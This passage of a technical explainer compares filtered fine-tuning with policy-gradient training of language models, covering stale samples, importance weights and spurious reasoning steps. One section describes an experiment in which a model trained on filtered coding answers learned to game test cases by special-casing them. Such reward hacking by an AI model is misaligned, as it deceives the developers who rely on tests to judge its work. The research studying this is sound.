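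Ordinary wrong answers lowered the average for all three models, while convincing ones raised it by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The benefit over GRPO is small and uneven. For the larger Qwen model, AIME 2024 rose from 11.0% to 14.7%, about one question, but OlympiadBench fell from 42.7% to 40.9%. The convincing answers came from a different model, so the result may not apply to methods that train on a model's own mistakes.

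Di and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hamdan and Yuret that also found near misses more useful than random wrong answers. This seems to conflict with the displacement experiments on GRPO, where nearly correct answers interfered most with the right ones. The findings can both be true because a near miss contains the most specific information about what went wrong but also the most correct steps, which are penalised too if a method penalises all tokens equally. The convincing answers may have avoided some of this interference because their errors were mainly false facts and misapplied theorems, which can lead to a solution quite unlike the correct one. Di and colleagues did not measure whether the right answers lost probability during training, so their results can't show whether this happened.

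## What changes when samples are reused or come from an older model?

Filtered fine-tuning and policy gradient are exactly equivalent only for the first step on fresh samples. Filtered fine-tuning usually takes many steps on one batch, and the two updates differ once training has moved the model away from the one that wrote the answers. On old samples, an uncorrected penalty on wrong answers keeps pushing the model away from its older version, while the filtered update shrinks as the model learns the batch. Filtered fine-tuning is therefore safer on old samples, but its steps can be much smaller than those of a correct policy gradient.

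Slow rewards can also make samples stale, even when no batch is reused. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that rewards for code or web tasks can take minutes or hours to arrive. Waiting for them before every update would leave the training hardware idle, so the answers often come from an older version of the model than the one being trained.

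### Why the scores stop averaging to zero

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the model that wrote the answers and $\pi_\theta$ the current one. The score $S$ is still the gradient of the current model's log-probability, but the average now runs over the old model's samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[S] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = -\nabla_\theta\, D(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

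Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(q\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. The signed reward is still $r = 2c - 1$, where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,r\,S\,] = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,c\,S\,] + \nabla_\theta\, D(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

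The last term pushes the current model away from the old one. It is zero on fresh samples, because the divergence is then at its minimum. Subtracting a baseline is also no longer harmless when samples are reused or come from an older model. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) caution in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* that the baseline term generally has a nonzero average unless the samples are on-policy.

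Suppose the two-answer model had a pass rate of 0.25 when it wrote the samples, and training has since raised it to 0.8. The scores are now 0.2 for the right answer and −0.8 for the wrong one. Doubling the filtered gradient gives 2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.10. The uncorrected signed gradient is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65. The true gradient, computed on fresh samples, is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The columns below give the expected updates at four current pass rates, using the same old samples.

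| Update | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards of ±1, fresh samples | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.020 |
| Doubled filtered update, old samples | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| Rewards of ±1, old samples, uncorrected | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.745 |

All three updates agree at the first step. When the pass rate reaches 0.99, the correct update is almost zero, but the uncorrected one has doubled because the old batch still contains three wrong answers for each right one.

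When there are only two possible answers, the extra push is harmless because any probability the wrong answer loses goes to the right one. A language model can instead shift that probability to new kinds of mistakes. Fresh samples would soon include those mistakes and training would penalise them, but the old batch contains few or none. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, plain REINFORCE on a fixed batch first improved Llama 3 8B's performance on GSM8K and then ruined it. By the end, most of the model's answers lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the checker needed to find the result.

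### Importance weights and clipping

Importance weighting corrects the mismatch by multiplying each old sample by the ratio of its current probability to its old one:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w\,r\,S\,] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,r\,S\,]$$

In the example, the right answer gets a weight of 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 and the wrong one gets 0.2/0.75 ≈ 0.27. With these weights, each answer contributes 0.16 to the signed gradient, for the correct total of 0.32. Doubling the right answer's contribution also gives 0.32, so the weights also restore the equivalence between filtered fine-tuning and policy gradient.

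The weight of a whole answer is a product of one ratio per token, so it can become very large or very small. For a 500-token answer, the weight is about 145 if every token has become 1% more likely, and about 0.007 if every token has become 1% less likely. A few answers can therefore dominate a batch. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) notes that the variance typically grows exponentially with answer length. It also proves that simpler weights can't replace these whole-answer ratios within a broad class of updates. Without a penalty for drifting from a reference model, the best policy is a stationary point only if the weights there are proportional to the ratios.

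Practical methods accept some error in exchange for less noise. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), on which GRPO builds, maximises

$$\min\big(w A,\; \text{clip}(w,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function limits $w$ to the stated range. Language-model versions usually compute $w$ separately for each token. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability is 20% above the old value, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once it is 20% below. In the two-answer model, right answers stop contributing at a pass rate of 0.30 and wrong ones at 0.40, after which the batch has no effect.

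Clipping suits training that takes only a few steps per batch. PPO made little progress on the fixed GSM8K batch in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* because most samples soon left the clipping range. RAFT++ adds both token weights and clipping to RAFT.

Both corrections need the old model's probabilities, which some training systems don't record. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a problem that can arise without them. The advantages in a group still add up to zero, but the right and wrong answers may have very different log-probabilities under the current model, in which case their contributions to the loss no longer balance.

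A KL penalty offers a way to use old samples without importance weights. If training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then at the optimum the adjusted reward

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

is the same for every answer. Subtracting its average gives every answer an advantage of zero, whichever model wrote it. For instance, with rewards of 1 and 0, $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference pass rate of 0.25, the optimal pass rate is about 0.71, and the adjusted reward is about 0.48 for both answers. The cost is that the model stops at 0.71 instead of continuing towards 1. Tang and colleagues build their method on this property. In a small simulation, it reached the optimum from old samples, while policy gradient with an ordinary KL penalty did not.

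### Filtered fine-tuning as expectation-maximisation

Policy gradient describes the first step on a batch. For a developer who keeps training on the same batch, expectation-maximisation gives a better account of where the model ends up. This is a general method for maximising a probability that depends on something unobserved, here which of the many possible right answers the model will write. Singh and colleagues use it to derive ReST-EM. For any distribution $q$ that contains only right answers, the pass rate $p_\theta$ of the current model satisfies

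$$\log p_\theta \;\ge\; -D(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The expectation step chooses the $q$ that makes the two sides equal for the old model. That choice is the distribution $\pi_+$ introduced earlier, the old model conditioned on being right:

$$\pi_+(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,c(y)}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

Sampling from the old model and discarding the wrong answers gives samples from exactly $q$, the old model's distribution restricted to correct answers. The maximisation step holds $q$ fixed and brings $\pi_\theta$ closer to it by minimising the cross-entropy loss on the kept answers. An exact round can't lower the bound, so it can't lower the pass rate on a question considered by itself.

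If training converges and the model is flexible enough, the result is $\pi_+$. Filtering removes the wrong answers and scales up the rest, so the right answers keep their relative odds. Suppose the old model gives one right answer a probability of 0.15, another right answer 0.05, and a wrong answer 0.80. After training converges, the two right answers have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, still a ratio of 3 to 1.

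Policy gradient with fresh samples starts in the same direction but ends with a different distribution over answers. It weights each answer by its current probability, so the more common right answer keeps growing relative to the other. If we apply small, exact policy-gradient steps directly to the logits of these three answers, the odds between the right ones grow from 3 to 1 to about 39 to 1 by the time the pass rate reaches 99%. Both models almost always answer correctly, but the one trained with policy gradient rarely gives the less common right answer.

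This may help explain why Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved PaLM 2-L's pass@k at every value of $k$ they tested, with the largest gain at $k = 1$. Zhu, Xia and colleagues, who drew new samples in every round, saw pass@k fall at larger $k$ when they trained on only correct answers. The models and recipes differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The expectation-maximisation view also justifies restarting from the base model in each round, because the target $\pi_+$ depends on the model that generated the samples, not on the model where optimisation begins. In Singh and colleagues' test with a smaller PaLM 2 model, restarting worked about as well as continuing from the latest model on the APPS programming problems, and much better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training data.

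ReST-EM only approximates these steps. It samples at temperature 0.7, which favours answers that were already common, and it ends each round when the reward on held-out problems stops improving, usually well before the model could match $\pi_+$. Some hard questions also get no correct samples. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, all 32 samples are wrong about 72% of the time.

New rounds give such questions another chance. Repeated rounds helped on MATH, as they did in Chaudhry's experiment, but not on APPS, which has about a third as many training problems. A second round on APPS lowered the test score although the training score kept rising, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting.

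### Filtered fine-tuning as a lower bound on reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the reward itself instead of its logarithm. With rewards of 1 and 0, the current pass rate is the average of $w\,c$ over the old samples. Since $w \ge 1 + \log w$ for any positive number,

$$p_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w\,c\,] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\,c\,(1 + \log w)\,\big]$$

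The gradient of the right-hand side is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,c\,S\,]$, which is the filtered update. Filtered fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the pass rate. At the old model, the bound and the true pass rate have the same value and slope, which again shows why the first step is an exact policy gradient. The bound loosens after that. In the two-answer example with an old pass rate of 0.25, the bound is 0.54 when the true pass rate is 0.8, and 0.60 when the true pass rate is 1.

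The same inequality explains why training on stale wrong answers can keep raising the estimated average reward without improving the model. Multiplying by a reward of −1 reverses the inequality, so replacing $w$ with $1 + \log w$ overestimates the reward from wrong answers. With signed rewards and a current pass rate of 0.99, the estimated average reward is about 3.1, although no model can score above 1.

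Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving each kept answer a weight of $q(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, where $q$ is a slightly delayed copy of the current model. They call the method importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT) and limit the weights to control their variance.

Reweighting old successes can have the same effect as new rounds of sampling, without collecting more data. Suppose there are two levers, one that always succeeds and one that succeeds half the time. The old policy pulls each equally often, so two-thirds of the successes come from the better lever. Filtered fine-tuning learns to pull it two-thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. If we weight the same successes by the new policy's probabilities and fit again, the odds of pulling the better lever rise from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. Repeating this raises them to 8 to 1, and eventually the policy always pulls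 the better lever.

Imitation falls short here, as in Russo's example with two options, only because the reward depends partly on luck. A checker that always gives the same answer the same grade removes that luck. Reweighting could still help a model whose training stops early or that can't fit all its data, but the lever example doesn't show this.

Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 selected reasoning solutions written by another model. Most of the baseline figures come from the earlier study that assembled the data. All scores are percentages.

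| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| iw-SFT, weights per token | 63.3 | 95.2 | 60.6 |
| iw-SFT, weights per answer | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

The ten-point gain on AIME is three questions out of 30. The 3.5-point gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is somewhat better evidence. Qin and Springenberg did not have the probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions, so they used the starting Qwen model's. The weights therefore measured how far training had moved Qwen rather than how far Qwen was from the source of the data, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) includes iw-SFT as a baseline and reports that iw-SFT behaved much like the paper's own method during training but finished with lower scores.

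### When an expert wrote the answers

Human or expert solutions are an extreme case of data from another source. Suppose the training set contains one expert answer $y^*$ to a question. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the fine-tuning gradient as an average over the current model's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

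The indicator in the numerator rewards only the expert's exact text, so a correct solution in different words gets no reward. Dividing by the denominator gives more weight to expert answers that are less likely under the model. *GFT* (2026) gives the same derivation and describes supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward.

The inverse probability appears because the expert's answer is in the data however unlikely the model is to write it. In general, the weight is an answer's probability under the data source divided by its probability under the current model. For a single expert answer, the numerator is 1. For fresh samples from the model itself, the two probabilities are equal, so the weight is 1 and the inverse-probability problem doesn't arise in the first step of filtered fine-tuning. For stale samples, the weight is $\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi_\theta$.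 In the two-answer example, the right answer's weight is 0.25/0.8 ≈ 0.31. This equals the ratio of the doubled filtered gradient, 0.10, to the true signed gradient, 0.32.

Wu and colleagues argue that the inverse-probability weight makes ordinary fine-tuning unstable and encourages overfitting to unusual text. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability:

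$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t)\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t)$$

The symbol sg means that training treats the factor as a constant when it computes the gradient. If only two tokens are possible at each position, ordinary fine-tuning pushes about ten times as hard on an expert token of probability 0.01 as on one of probability 0.9. DFT reverses this, pushing about nine times as hard on the more likely token.

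Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics solutions. These are average scores over five benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

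The gains are large, but they may not come only from removing a distortion. DFT strengthens tokens that the model already favours, which tends to concentrate its probability on fewer continuations. Wu and colleagues tested at temperature 1, where a more concentrated model makes fewer random errors. Testing with greedy decoding would show how much of the gain remains without random sampling. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026) found that DFT was unstable on some tasks outside the reasoning problems where it works well.

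When a model trains on its own fresh samples, there is no sampling mismatch for the extra probability factor to correct. If we apply the factor to whole answers anyway, the expected update follows the gradient of half the sum of the squared probabilities of the right answers. This objective rewards the model for concentrating probability on one right answer, even when its pass rate doesn't change.

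### Giving stale right and wrong answers different weights

Since the danger comes mainly from stale wrong answers, a method can reweight only those. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (TOPR) uses the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for right answers and multiplies the gradient of each wrong answer by $\min(w, 1)$. As a wrong answer becomes less likely, its penalty shrinks to zero. A right answer keeps its full weight even if the model has become unlikely to write it, so training can make it likely again. In the two-answer example at a current pass rate of 0.8, the TOPR update is 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21, between the doubled filtered update of 0.10 and the correct 0.32.

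The experiments used Llama 3 8B with 16 old answers to each GSM8K question and 32 to each MATH question. TOPR nearly doubled the untrained model's first-attempt score on MATH. On GSM8K, training on right answers alone was stable but ended with a substantially lower score than TOPR. Including wrong answers helped most on questions that the model rarely or never solved. Some of the improvement was in format, since TOPR sharply reduced the number of answers missing the required closing phrase.

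Limiting the importance weight to 1 mattered mainly under harsher training conditions. In the standard set-up, unlimited weights worked as well as TOPR because the training software capped the size of each gradient. When that cap was a hundred times higher and 60% of the answers were wrong, training with unlimited weights raised the share of invalid solutions from 12% to 31%, while TOPR still improved the model.

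Arnal and colleagues use no importance weights and change only the baseline. Their method, asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), weights each old answer by $r - V$, where $r$ is the reward and $V$ is the baseline. With rewards of 1 and 0, setting $V = 0$ gives filtered fine-tuning. The choice of $V$ doesn't affect the expected update on fresh samples, but on old samples it changes the final model.

Arnal and colleagues work out the final model for the case where training adjusts the logits of whole answers directly. If $V$ is below the old model's average reward, $V_{\text{old}}$, training converges to

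$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,(r(y) - V) - \tau\big)}{V_{\text{old}} - V}$$

where the constant $\tau$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the earlier example with right answers at 0.15 and 0.05 and a wrong answer at 0.80. With $V = 0$, the formula gives 0.75 and 0.25, the same result as expectation-maximisation. With $V = 0.1$, it gives 0.95 and 0.05, and above about 0.11 the less common right answer disappears. Giving wrong answers more weight therefore costs variety, even when every surviving answer is right.

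The loss of options becomes abrupt when the baseline $V$ reaches the old average reward. In a simulation with 100 options and an average reward of about 0.54, many options survived with baselines just below that value, but only one survived at or above it. The mean reward is also the usual baseline in GRPO-style training. In the two-answer model with rewards of ±1, this baseline produces a push of 0.375 at every current pass rate, so training has no built-in stopping point.

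Language models behaved similarly. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with rewards of ±1, updating the model that generated the answers only every 250 training steps. All seven runs that used the mean reward as the baseline collapsed, while seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower were more stable. Lowering the baseline much further slowed learning, and training accuracy was generally best just below the mean. Giving stale wrong answers slightly less weight therefore worked better than ignoring them.

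*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline by some amount is equivalent to adding that amount of ordinary fine-tuning on all the old answers, right and wrong. A small reduction works because this added imitation pulls the model back towards its older version, countering the push away from it. Cao and colleagues interpret the change as a form of pessimism, the principle that a system learning from fixed data should discount choices that the data rarely cover.

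TOPR seems to need the opposite adjustment. It worked best when right answers supplied only 10–20% of the total weight. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the mean reward is zero, but a baseline of 0.7 achieves this share by giving right answers a weight of 0.3 and wrong answers a weight of −1.7. TOPR can use such a high baseline because its importance weights shrink the penalty on wrong answers as they become rare. AsymRE doesn't shrink the penalty this way, so it needs a lower baseline to remain stable.

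The same finding led to a way of choosing training data that is nearly the opposite of filtered fine-tuning. From 64 answers to each question, TOPR kept only the first right one and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Over several rounds of training, the model reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% when answers were chosen at random. The method helped less in early rounds on MATH, where right answers were scarce.

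AsymRE's advantage over GRPO is less settled. Arnal and colleagues found that AsymRE learned faster and reached higher final accuracy than GRPO on stale data, but they say that further tests are needed. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), which also compares the two on stale data, reports an average of 48.4% for AsymRE and 46.4% for GRPO over seven mathematics benchmarks. AsymRE was 9.0 points ahead on MATH-500 and 5.4 ahead on GSM8K, but 4.5 behind on AMC 2023 and 4.3 behind on AIME 2025.

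## What else does a correct-answer filter reinforce?

Filtered fine-tuning reinforces everything in a kept answer, including faulty steps, irrelevant remarks and unwanted habits of reasoning. With fresh samples, however, a habit that is equally common in right and wrong answers is not reinforced on average. A habit is reinforced when it appears more often in the kept answers than in what the model would write at that point in training. Training against wrong answers can cancel that excess, but no method that rewards only the final answer can distinguish a sound solution from one that reaches the right answer by luck.

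*ContextRL* (2026) gives a physics example in which a model was asked about a picture of two pairs of magnets. The model chose the right option but said the first pair attract each other, although the picture shows two south poles face to face. The solution passes a check on the final answer, so filtered fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in it, including the false statement.

### How an unrelated habit gets stronger

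Let $u$ be 1 if an answer shows some habit, such as restating the question, and 0 if it doesn't. Treat the habit as a single choice that the model makes with probability $q$, so that its score is $u - q$. If a share $q_0$ of the sampled answers show the habit, the expected pushes on it are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{right answers only:} \quad & \text{Cov}(c,u) + p\,(q_0 - q) \\
\text{rewards of } {\pm 1}\text{:} \quad & 2\,\text{Cov}(c,u) + (2p-1)(q_0 - q) \\
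\text{pass rate as baseline:} \quad & \text{Cov}(c,u)
\end{aligned}
$$

The covariance is positive if the habit is more common in right answers, negative if it is more common in wrong ones, and zero if equally common in both. On fresh samples $q_0 = q$, so only the covariance remains, and training does not push an unrelated habit up or down on average. A faulty step that often leads to a wrong answer has a negative covariance, so even training on right answers alone makes it rarer.

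Finite batches depart from this average. If half of the model's answers show a habit and the developer keeps ten correct ones, then about a third of the time at least seven or at most three of the ten will show it. One small training step on such a batch hardly matters. But if training continues until the model reproduces the batch, its share of answers with the habit will match the batch's accidental share, and the next round of sampling will start from there. Each such round reduces variety by a tenth on average, measured by $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of answers that show the habit. With 2,000 kept answers the reduction is one part in 2,000, so this drift mainly affects habits tied to a single question.

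A baseline equal to the pass rate reduces this noise, especially on easy questions. But with a fixed batch, any chance correlation between the habit and correctness produces the same push on the habit at every step.

Changing the prompt has a more systematic effect. Suppose a habit appears in 50% of answers sampled with a special prompt and 30% of answers sampled without it, and the developer deletes that prompt before training. These are the expected pushes at a pass rate of 0.8. In the last two rows, the habit appears in 40% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones.

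| Habit | Special prompt during training | Right answers only | Rewards of ±1 | Pass rate as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to correctness | kept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated to correctness | deleted | +0.16 | +0.12 | 0 |
| More common in wrong answers | kept | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| More common in wrong answers | deleted | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.08 |

In the last row, the filter discards more than a third of the answers that show the habit. Training on the kept answers still strengthens the habit, because it appears in 40% of them and the model would otherwise show it 30% of the time. Training on samples from an older model also strengthens the habit if that model showed it more often than the current one does.

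### Spurious steps in correct solutions

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied how unwanted steps limit filtered fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then sampled correct solutions from that model and fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on them. This worked as well as fine-tuning on twice as many problems with solutions from the larger models. But when they kept the same problems and increased the number of correct solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, test error stopped falling, and on GSM8K it rose.

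A correct-answer filter can also keep solutions with spurious steps, which are wrong or irrelevant but don't prevent a right answer. One problem asks how much more money Betty needs for a $100 wallet if she has half the price, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that. The model correctly adds the gifts to get 45, then states Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars. It ignores this number, calculates 100 ÷ 2 = 50, and finishes with 50 − 45 = 5, which is right. A model trained on such text may learn to associate the useless step with the valid one that follows.

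To test this explanation, Setlur and colleagues took correct solutions and inserted steps after which the model usually failed. Every solution still ended with the right answer. A model trained on these solutions performed worse than the model that had supplied the steps, and often produced more such steps. This shows that spurious steps can do harm, but not how much of the original plateau they caused, because the test used more of them than the model would write naturally. The inserted steps also make $q_0$ larger than $q$, so the cancellation that protects fresh samples doesn't apply.

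Their remedy uses wrong answers to find bad steps. For each step of a wrong answer, they sample continuations and estimate the chance that at least one of five would reach the correct answer. They cut the wrong answer off at the first step with the lowest estimate, then use DPO to train the model to prefer a correct solution to the truncated one. The result matched ordinary fine-tuning on eight times as many synthetic problems. DPO on arbitrary pairs of right and wrong answers did not improve on the fine-tuned model, so the gain depended on locating the bad steps. On MATH, also looking for low-value steps in correct solutions reduced the error further.

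A spurious step shows up in continuations only if it lowers the model's chance of success. If the model nearly always recovers, the step looks harmless or even useful, and training can reinforce it. Setlur and colleagues found a related limit in a path-finding puzzle, where the step-level method helped a lightly trained model but not one that had memorised its training data.

### How often is a right answer reached by wrong reasoning?

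Estimates of how many right answers in mathematics come with flawed reasoning range from almost none to 40%. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a right answer as flawed if any step was logically invalid. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, they found flaws in 20–40% of the right answers from three models. But *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare solutions with reference solutions, reports that right answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning on MATH-500. It found the combination often when models had to choose the better of two replies. This makes sense, since a guess between two options is right half the time, while few wrong derivations end in the correct number.

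Differences in the problems and in what counts as a flaw probably explain some of the disagreement, and false alarms may explain more. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) manually checked 90 correct solutions in which a 7-billion-parameter judge had flagged errors, and found that only 44.4% of the flagged steps contained real errors. With a similar rate of false alarms, an estimate of 30% would fall to about 13%. Ding and colleagues also found that many judges objected to trivial things like unsimplified fractions.

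*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the flaws into six types. The most serious is the "miracle step", in which the model bypasses its own chain of reasoning to reach the right answer. The paper links these steps to memorised answers, but notes that the evidence is correlational and that easy or guessable problems could also produce them.

Resampling avoids the need for a judge. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) cut off solutions by two 30-billion-parameter models after 90% of the reasoning and sampled new endings. For the shortest right answers to hard problems, as few as 74% of the new endings were also right. Longer right answers were more reliable. The 74% rate shows that the outcome was still uncertain near the end and that some of the right answers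 were lucky, though it doesn't prove that the earlier steps were faulty.

### Clean programs that taught a model to game tests

On the forum LessWrong, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, describe an experiment in which a filter removed all the bad outcomes and training still made them more common. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as an exception, which they call a hack. The procedure had three steps:

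1. Sample answers with a system prompt that tells the model to pass the tests even if it must special-case its solution.
2. Discard the hacks.
3. Train on the remaining answers with the system prompt deleted.

The prompt led to hacks 28% of the time. The researchers drew ten answers per problem, kept one that wasn't a hack, and checked the set by hand, removing two or three hacks that an AI judge had missed. This left 146 training examples. After training, the model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems from the same task. As a control, the researchers trained on the same kind of filtered answers but kept the system prompt, and hacking fell.

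The change of prompt therefore explains the increase. The training answers are sampled under one prompt, but the model is trained to produce them under another. Although the programs were clean, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that 50% of the reasoning texts before them mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one, the model considered adding a condition "to work around the incorrect expectations", then wrote the correct function. This matches the last row of the earlier table. Thinking about the tests is probably more common in hacks than in the kept answers, but it is still more common in the kept answers than in what the model would write without the prompt.

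Training on the same answers made GPT-4o hack more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hack less. In every case, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The formulas may explain the mixed results. If gaming tests already comes up more often in a model's reasoning than in the kept answers, $q_0 - q$ is negative and training weakens the habit. Because the answers also affected other models, the effect probably doesn't come entirely from hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up.

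A commenter on the Alignment Forum pointed out that filtering is itself a difference between training and evaluation. It is, but hacking fell in the control, which used the same filter. Another commenter questioned the claim that training on clean answers without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with it. The model trained on hacks may have learned to hack mainly when told to, so the comparison could overstate the effect. Several commenters suggested training on the programs without the reasoning, which would show whether the model learns to hack from the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable.

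The experiment covers one coding task and its multiple-choice variant. The researchers think the mechanism is "almost certainly" not why leading models game tests today. Few developers would ask for hacks when they collect training data. But it is common to sample with a helpful prompt and train without it. STaR does this with its hints, so reasoning that works backwards from a known answer could become a habit in the same way.

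### Does policy gradient have the same limitation?

Policy gradient with a final-answer reward gets no more information about individual steps than a filter does. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) concluded that outcome feedback is enough for accurate final answers, but that sound reasoning needs feedback on the steps or an approximation of it. Consistent with this, when Ding and colleagues trained a model using GRPO on both right and wrong answers, accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of the right answers still had flawed reasoning. Conditioning a model on success would also leave the flawed share of right answers unchanged on any one question, because it doesn't change how likely those answers are relative to one another.

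An outcome reward can still improve reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that outcome-only GRPO favours reasoning that tracks whether each step is valid, provided that the final result is tightly coupled to the correctness of the steps. This is a positive covariance in the formulas above, and filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples would benefit from it too.

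Including wrong answers in training does help reduce habits that come from a mismatch between sampling and training. With the group mean as the baseline, the weights add up to zero and the term in $q_0 - q$ disappears. In the test-gaming experiment, giving the discarded hacks a negative weight should therefore have weakened the unwanted reasoning, though the researchers didn't try it. *Steering RL Training* provides some indirect support. It compares ways to stop a model from exploiting a loophole during reinforcement learning. Penalising detected hacks reduced hacking more than screening them out did, but it lowered performance somewhat when the detector was less accurate.

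Separating sound right answers from flawed ones takes extra information. Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to find flawed right answers, then gave sound answers a reward of +1, flawed ones 0 and wrong ones −1. Since GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, a flawed answer gets a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber sound ones and a negative advantage when the reverse is true. In a group of ten with two sound, two flawed and six wrong answers, the mean is −0.4, and the flawed answers are 0.4 above it. With six sound, two flawed and two wrong, the mean is 0.4, and the flawed answers are 0.4 below it. This method beat ordinary GRPO on AIME and GPQA Diamond at nearly every checkpoint and reduced the share of flawed answers.

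In an earlier trial, Ding and colleagues gave flawed right answers the full penalty of −1. Accuracy on AIME 2024 at first rose more slowly than with the ordinary reward, but it ended higher. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Using a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients, they prove that mediocre answers can absorb probability and stall training if they start out more likely than the best ones. Giving the mediocre answers a low reward can then speed up learning. Flawed right answers are mediocre in this sense if the aim is sound reasoning.

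Qian and colleagues instead sample eight new endings from 90% of the way through each answer's reasoning and replace the answer's reward with their success rate. This reduces the credit for lucky answers and the penalty on wrong answers whose reasoning was nearly right. The scores below are percentages, averaged over three years of AIME for mathematics and two versions of LiveCodeBench for programming.

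| Model and task | Before training | GRPO | New endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, mathematics | 89.3 | 90.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, mathematics | 87.8 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, programming | 70.0 | 71.7 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, programming | 67.3 | 72.6 | 74.5 |

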